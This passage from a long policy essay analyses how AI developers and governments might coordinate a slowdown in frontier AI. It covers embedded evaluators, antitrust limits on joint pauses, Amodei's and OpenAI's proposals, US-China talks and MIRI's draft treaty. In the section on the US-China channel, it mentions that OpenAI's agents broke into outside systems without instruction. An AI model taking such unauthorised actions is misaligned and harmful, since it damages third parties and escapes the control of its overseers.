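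Amodei and Anthropic both compare the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Bank supervision is evidence that outsiders can work inside a company for years without ruining its business. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and a process refined over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can give orders, whereas METR can publish a warning but can't stop a training run.

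Even so, embedded evaluators could answer some questions that outsiders can't. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that the company had postponed its training run in November. An evaluator with access to internal schedules could confirm the old date and the new one without revealing anything about the model.

### Limits on computing and limits on research

A limit on computing power is easier to check than a limit on research. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a building and a lot of electricity, and a violator has to hide all of them. A better training method may begin as one researcher's idea, followed by experiments too small for the agreement to cover.

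Progress in research can also make a limit on computing less useful. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year, then after three years a training run within the limit can achieve what would have taken eight times as much computing at the start. Inspectors would find no violation, even though the models would be far more capable. The parties could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring smaller data centres under inspection and affect more ordinary business.

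Anthropic's 14-day wait, which restricts the use of a new model in research, is one of the harder limits to check. Network taps and power meters would help little, because AI systems doing research look much like AI systems serving customers from the outside. An evaluator could check the company's internal records of who used the model and for what, and ask the researchers, but someone would still have to decide whether a given project counts as exempt safety work.

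A ban on developing more efficient algorithms would be even harder to check, because inspectors would have to read the research to know whether a team had broken the rule. Developers guard that research closely. Anthropic has let METR see almost everything its own risk assessors see, but it withholds the architecture of its models.

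## Governments as enforcers and as parties

Unlike an evaluator such as METR, a government can order a developer to stop a training run or fine it for starting one. If the penalties for racing were severe enough, a developer would be better off holding back no matter how little it trusted its rivals. But American law is currently more likely to punish developers for agreeing to slow down than for racing.

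### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves ("per se"), regardless of the companies' reasons. A deal between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has the same form, since competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

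The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead considers several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which other developers also have to pause when one model fails a safety test.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still limits another's output |
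| The developers sign a pausing agreement with each other | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| A statute orders developers to stop above a danger threshold | Very little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Commitment, notice to other members, verification and penalties would all make a pause more believable. A court could also use each of them as proof that competitors had made an agreement.

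A safety justification might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. An engineers' association told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Felstead thinks judges might be more generous about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government did not.

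Developers need more trust in one another if they fear being sued for holding back together. In the assurance game, each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, and each must be at least two-thirds confident that its rival will do so. If holding back together also brings each an expected legal cost of 0.5, that threshold rises to 80 percent. At a cost of 1, holding back is only just worthwhile for a developer that is certain its rival will do the same.

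Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Anyone can file a lawsuit, so this one is little guide to how a court would rule, but it shows that a developer's public attempts to reassure its rivals can become evidence against it.

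### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to work together on safety, Business Today reported.

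Antitrust officials mostly sided with Lehane. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their remarks. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, so no exemption is needed. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a specific concern. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than people arguing about a waiver suggest.

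Much of this disagreement comes from conflating sharing safety information with coordinating the pace of development. Developers can warn each other about a security flaw or a dangerous behaviour in their models without agreeing on when to train the next ones. The officials' favourite precedent, a 2014 policy statement, told companies they could share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq notes that this statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly finds only partial protection in existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research. The discussions Lehane was talking about appear to concern cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. He could therefore be right about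 those discussions even if Amodei is right about a joint slowdown.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their data. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the exemption has become part of the annual defence bill. As described, it would not protect two developers that agreed to postpone their training runs, so Congress may settle only the easier question of information sharing.

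Some people oppose any antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports worries in Washington that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism for safety agreements, with conditions that stop companies from using it to cover ordinary collusion.

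Even a well-drafted waiver would only remove a penalty for restraint, without creating one for racing. That could be enough for developers with the payoffs of an assurance game. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma could legally sign an agreement, but each would still have reason to break it, so a law that requires restraint would be more useful to them than one that permits it.

### What the developers asked for

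More than 1,200 AI company employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its own models to the attack on Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to help develop them.

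The statement was easy to sign because it included no request for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause but did want to be able to have one later. Even a developer that planned to race could endorse research into ways of slowing down, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would do once those tools existed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly, as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

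OpenAI went further in September, saying that voluntary commitments were no longer adequate and asking Congress for binding rules before the end of the year, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The company also endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against.

Amodei's essay of 30 November gave the most detailed plan. It has five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out:

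- Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier developer would admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's.
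- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety measures had improved to match.

The power to block training matters most for a joint slowdown, because it lets a government act before a rival has built the model that others fear. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but he proposes no numbers and leaves them to the agency. That may be sensible, since the right level will change, but it means developers can't yet tell from his plan which of their own or their rivals' models the law would block.

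He wants the law to be compulsory, like the laws on aircraft and medicines, because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. The law should leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas, and obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for harm the company causes.

Some critics think all this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the principles but doubts that audits and risk reports would have much force. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's frontier AI law and keeps another as its real policy. If a company that asks for regulation does this, less willing companies will probably do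 it too.

### An agreement without an enforcer

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that the laboratories themselves agree on a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI presents this as a human perspective on AI, to be considered alongside commercial and national perspectives that favour competition.

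OpenAI suggests measuring capability by combining perplexity with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so a better model has a lower score. A model that on average gives the right word a probability of one in 16 has a perplexity of 16. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

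One reason is that models don't all divide text in the same way. Suppose another developer's model also gives each right word a one-in-16 chance but splits every word into two pieces. It might give each piece a one-in-four chance, so its perplexity per piece would be only 4, although the two models predict equally well. A common formula could correct for that, but outsiders still couldn't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

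The proposal gives governments no specific role, and does not say who would check the limits or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed one. Diario TI sees this as the main difference from Amodei's plan, which relies on law. The omission is also odd because OpenAI itself had asked for binding rules two months earlier. If competitors agreed on a maximum capability for their products, they would come close to the output restriction that Felstead warns about, and nobody could punish a member that broke the agreement. Amodei did welcome the metric as a step towards a common measure, which a regulator could use, so the two plans might work better together than either would alone.

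### Who gains from regulation

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he is alarmed when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He suspects them of seeking barriers to new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned firms writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Gomez has a commercial interest in keeping rules light, but so do most people who know the industry well.

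Amodei responds that the law should apply only to frontier companies. This spares a small firm until it reaches the frontier, when it would suddenly face the full cost. Audits costing $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 10 percent from one that earns $200 million. The critics therefore have a fair point about testing and paperwork.

The waiting period would probably have the opposite effect, because it applies when a developer has a much more capable model to use. It would therefore delay the leader most and give others time to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for it. The capture objection is strongest against an exemption that let the current leaders set limits for everyone without a public body's approval.

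### Trusting the regulator instead

A law can let a developer rely on a regulator instead of on each rival separately. A developer that is 80 percent confident in each of four rivals can, as before, be only 41 percent confident in all of them. If it believes that a regulator has an 80 percent chance of enforcing a law that all four would then obey, it can be 80 percent confident in all of them. But if the regulator fails to enforce the law, the developer loses that assurance about all four at once.

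The most obvious way for a government enforcer to fail is to have too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a blueprint that OpenAI published in June. The blueprint would require every frontier model to be tested before release by CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI. But CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the test was not finished by a deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only when CAISI had enough staff to finish the test on time.

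Officials may also choose not to punish breaches they detect. In a prisoner's dilemma where a developer gains 1 by cheating, a fine of 4 with a 50 percent chance of detection gives an expected fine of 2, which is enough to deter cheating. If the government punishes only 40 percent of the breaches it detects, the expected fine falls to 0.8, less than the gain from cheating. Leaving states free to regulate, as Amodei wants, would help by adding a second enforcer. If a state independently imposed the same fine for half of the detected breaches, at least one government would act on a detected breach 70 percent of the time, raising the expected fine to at least 1.4.

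Freedom Bunker quotes a broader objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A government with power over every frontier model might use that power to favour friendly companies or get better models for itself. Courts, published standards and several independent agencies could limit this, though each also slows enforcement.

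The current administration's record gives developers reason to doubt that any policy will last. In September, President Trump dismissed worries about AI safety as a "hoax", then signed the voluntary White House Accord by the end of the month. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Actualno.com, and a new president will take office two years later. If a government has a 10 percent chance each year of abandoning enforcement, it has a 66 percent chance of enforcing a slowdown for four years.

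A statute is harder to undo than an agency's guidance or a president's order, because both houses of Congress have to vote to repeal it. But Amodei's plan lets an agency make the most important choices, which are the thresholds and the length of the wait. A president who disliked the law could get around it without a repeal by appointing people who set the thresholds so high that no model ever reached them. Congress could reduce this risk by writing a minimum wait into the statute.

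### The US and Chinese texts

American law cannot stop a Chinese developer from racing, so the two governments would need to reach some understanding. They took a small step after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Each published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the American account, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's.

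| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", which it said both sides had agreed to use | "AI" |
| Talks | A US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits | A China-US AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Emergencies | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
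| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The substance is nearly identical, but the two governments differed publicly over the name, including whether they had agreed on one. The name matters because "superintelligence" usually excludes ordinary models, so a government that wanted to avoid an awkward call could say that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident". This risk is small because the White House uses the term for all AI.

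A larger gap is that nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end.

The channel between Washington and Beijing could still be valuable. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems without anyone telling them to. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to judge whether the attack was deliberate. Suppose Beijing puts the chance at 30 percent, and that Washington would always call after an accident but would also call 80 percent of the time after a deliberate attack, to deny it. A call would then lower Beijing's estimate only to about 26 percent. If Washington also handed over records of what the agents did, which it would always do after an accident but only 10 percent of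 the time after a deliberate attack, the estimate would fall to 4 percent. The channel's value therefore depends more on what information the two sides agree to send than on how quickly they can call.

### What November added

Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought a treaty like those on nuclear arms was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

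Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

Without a text, it is hard to say what either side promised. A person could be "involved" by approving every strike, or by switching on a system that then chooses its own targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions people must make. Those commanders would technically keep the agreement even if they approved whatever the machine suggested.

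Verification would be nearly impossible too. An inspector might confirm that a weapon requires human approval, but its owner could remove that requirement with a software update on the first day of a war.

The understanding may restrain both countries even without enforcement, because neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake and each has its own reasons to keep people in charge of the gravest decisions. This is reliability in Henry's sense, and it would weaken once speed began to matter more than caution. A jointly written sentence would at least give officials on each side something to quote to their own generals.

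Trump also said at the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Chan suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve these discussions. But a lead large enough to reassure Washington could also make Beijing less willing to slow down. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that is far enough behind keeps racing even when it expects the leader to pause.

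### Partners that depend on American models

Countries that build no frontier models worry instead that another government could restrict their access to them. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration restricted several new American models with few published rules. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, Nolan reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

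Export controls limit what foreign nationals may receive, even when they are inside the United States. A company that can't reliably tell its customers' nationality may have to withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did. The withdrawal interrupted service for American and allied customers alike, and it also showed allied governments that their hospitals, banks and cyber defences could lose a tool because of a decision they had no part in.

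An ally's fear of being cut off from American models resembles the fear of abandonment in alliances, although no treaty promised it access. Suppose American models are worth 10 a year to an ally, and a weaker model of its own would be worth 6. If the ally loses only that year's benefit in a cut-off, it should keep relying on American models unless it thinks the yearly risk is above 40 percent. If a sudden cut-off also does damage worth 10, the limit is 20 percent. An ally that thinks the risk is above its limit has a reason to build its own frontier model, which would add another developer to any future slowdown.

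One suspension is weak evidence that the United States is an unreliable partner. Access resumed within weeks, and an ally that feared misuse of the models may have welcomed the delay. An agreement to give allies notice before future restrictions, like the "no-surprise policy" on American forces in Europe, would address much of the concern with little downside.

Dependence also gives Washington a way to enforce an agreement, because it can withhold its best models from countries that break the rules. That threat works only if countries that obey can expect to keep their access, and an unexplained suspension weakens that expectation.

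### What a government can deliver

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. Leaders negotiate with each other, and each must also get the result accepted at home. A country's win-set, in his terms, is the set of agreements that its domestic groups would accept. Two governments can make a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

Suppose the US and China are negotiating how many months to pause AI training. The US Senate would accept up to nine, and Beijing wants at least six because a shorter pause would not let Chinese companies catch up, so the two countries could agree on any length from six to nine months. If AI companies then persuade enough senators to reject any pause longer than four months, no deal is possible, even if both presidents would sign one for nine.

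Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a deal because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it can't get the deal carried out at home. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so a president can easily promise more than he can deliver. He can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but his successor can drop it as easily as he made it.

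Domestic limits are useful in bargaining. A president who can truthfully say that the Senate will accept only four months may get better terms than one who could sign anything, just as Schelling's buyer got a better price by making his bet. The other side has to judge whether the president is telling the truth, because one who could deliver nine months might make the same claim.

The developers' public statements can affect diplomacy even if none of them binds a company. American companies that ask for rules are less likely to lobby against a treaty that contains them, which widens the American win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home. Some of the same proposals may shrink China's. Amodei pairs his domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres. This combination may win votes in Congress, but Beijing could see a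 slowdown on those terms as a plan to keep it behind.

China's leaders need consent from fewer people, so they run less risk of involuntary defection. But China has no opposition party or independent press to expose a voluntary breach, which gives its partners another reason for doubt. An American president who secretly let companies race would have to hide it from Congress and reporters as well as from Beijing.

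AI Futures Project suggests it may be good to begin with domestic regulation, although its earlier plan put international coordination before serious domestic rules. The two-level game supports this order, because a government that has already made its companies wait 60 days has shown that it can carry out a promise to do so. But a country that slows down first has less to offer later in exchange for the other's restraint.

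### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a far more ambitious agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

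The draft limits the total number of calculations that go into training a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

The agreement would prohibit anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, because it used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient and bans groups of advanced chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites.

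Sixteen such chips running at half their peak speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. They would need about two years to reach the prohibited level but only about a week to reach 10²² calculations. The chip limit would therefore prevent prohibited training fairly well, but a small hidden group of chips could easily carry out a run that requires approval.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join a coalition, which would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose economic sanctions on states that stayed out.

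These tools look adequate against most countries, which need foreign chips and trade with the United States, China or both. They are much weaker against the United States and China themselves. These two would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and neither could expect the other to accept its verdict on a suspected breach. Each would rely on its own intelligence and on the threat to resume training, as in a repeated game with no enforcer. Adding other major powers to the council might make its judgements fairer, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

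Withdrawal poses an equally difficult problem. Arms treaties commonly let a member leave after giving notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. A notice period of that length protects the other members only if they can use it to respond. A country with 100,000 advanced chips could perform 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times the prohibited level, in about 12 days. The other members would know as soon as it began, because its chips would be in monitored sites, but they would have time to do little more than start their own training runs.

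A safer clause would require a country to dismantle its largest data centres or leave them under inspection before withdrawing. Each government would like its rival to accept that clause but would hesitate to accept it itself. Agreement becomes harder the longer the halt is meant to last, because no government can be sure what it will want in twenty years.

Amodei also objects to the aim itself. He thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, since AI could bring great benefits and he believes developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI, cost industry heavily, end the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian control, but they argue that racing is worse. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and governments reject far smaller risks from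 nuclear power.

That comparison is persuasive for anyone who accepts the estimate. A government that puts the chance at 1 percent, or thinks careful regulation could remove most of it, may reasonably prefer Amodei's rules to decades without more capable AI. Two governments that disagree about the danger would also distrust each other's reasons for signing.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They wrote it so that leaders would have a text ready if a disaster or a warning changed their minds, and they describe stages by which countries could build up to it. The September incident channel could serve as an early stage if the two governments agreed on what to report. It would give them some practice in reporting honestly to each other about AI before a halt depended on their doing so.
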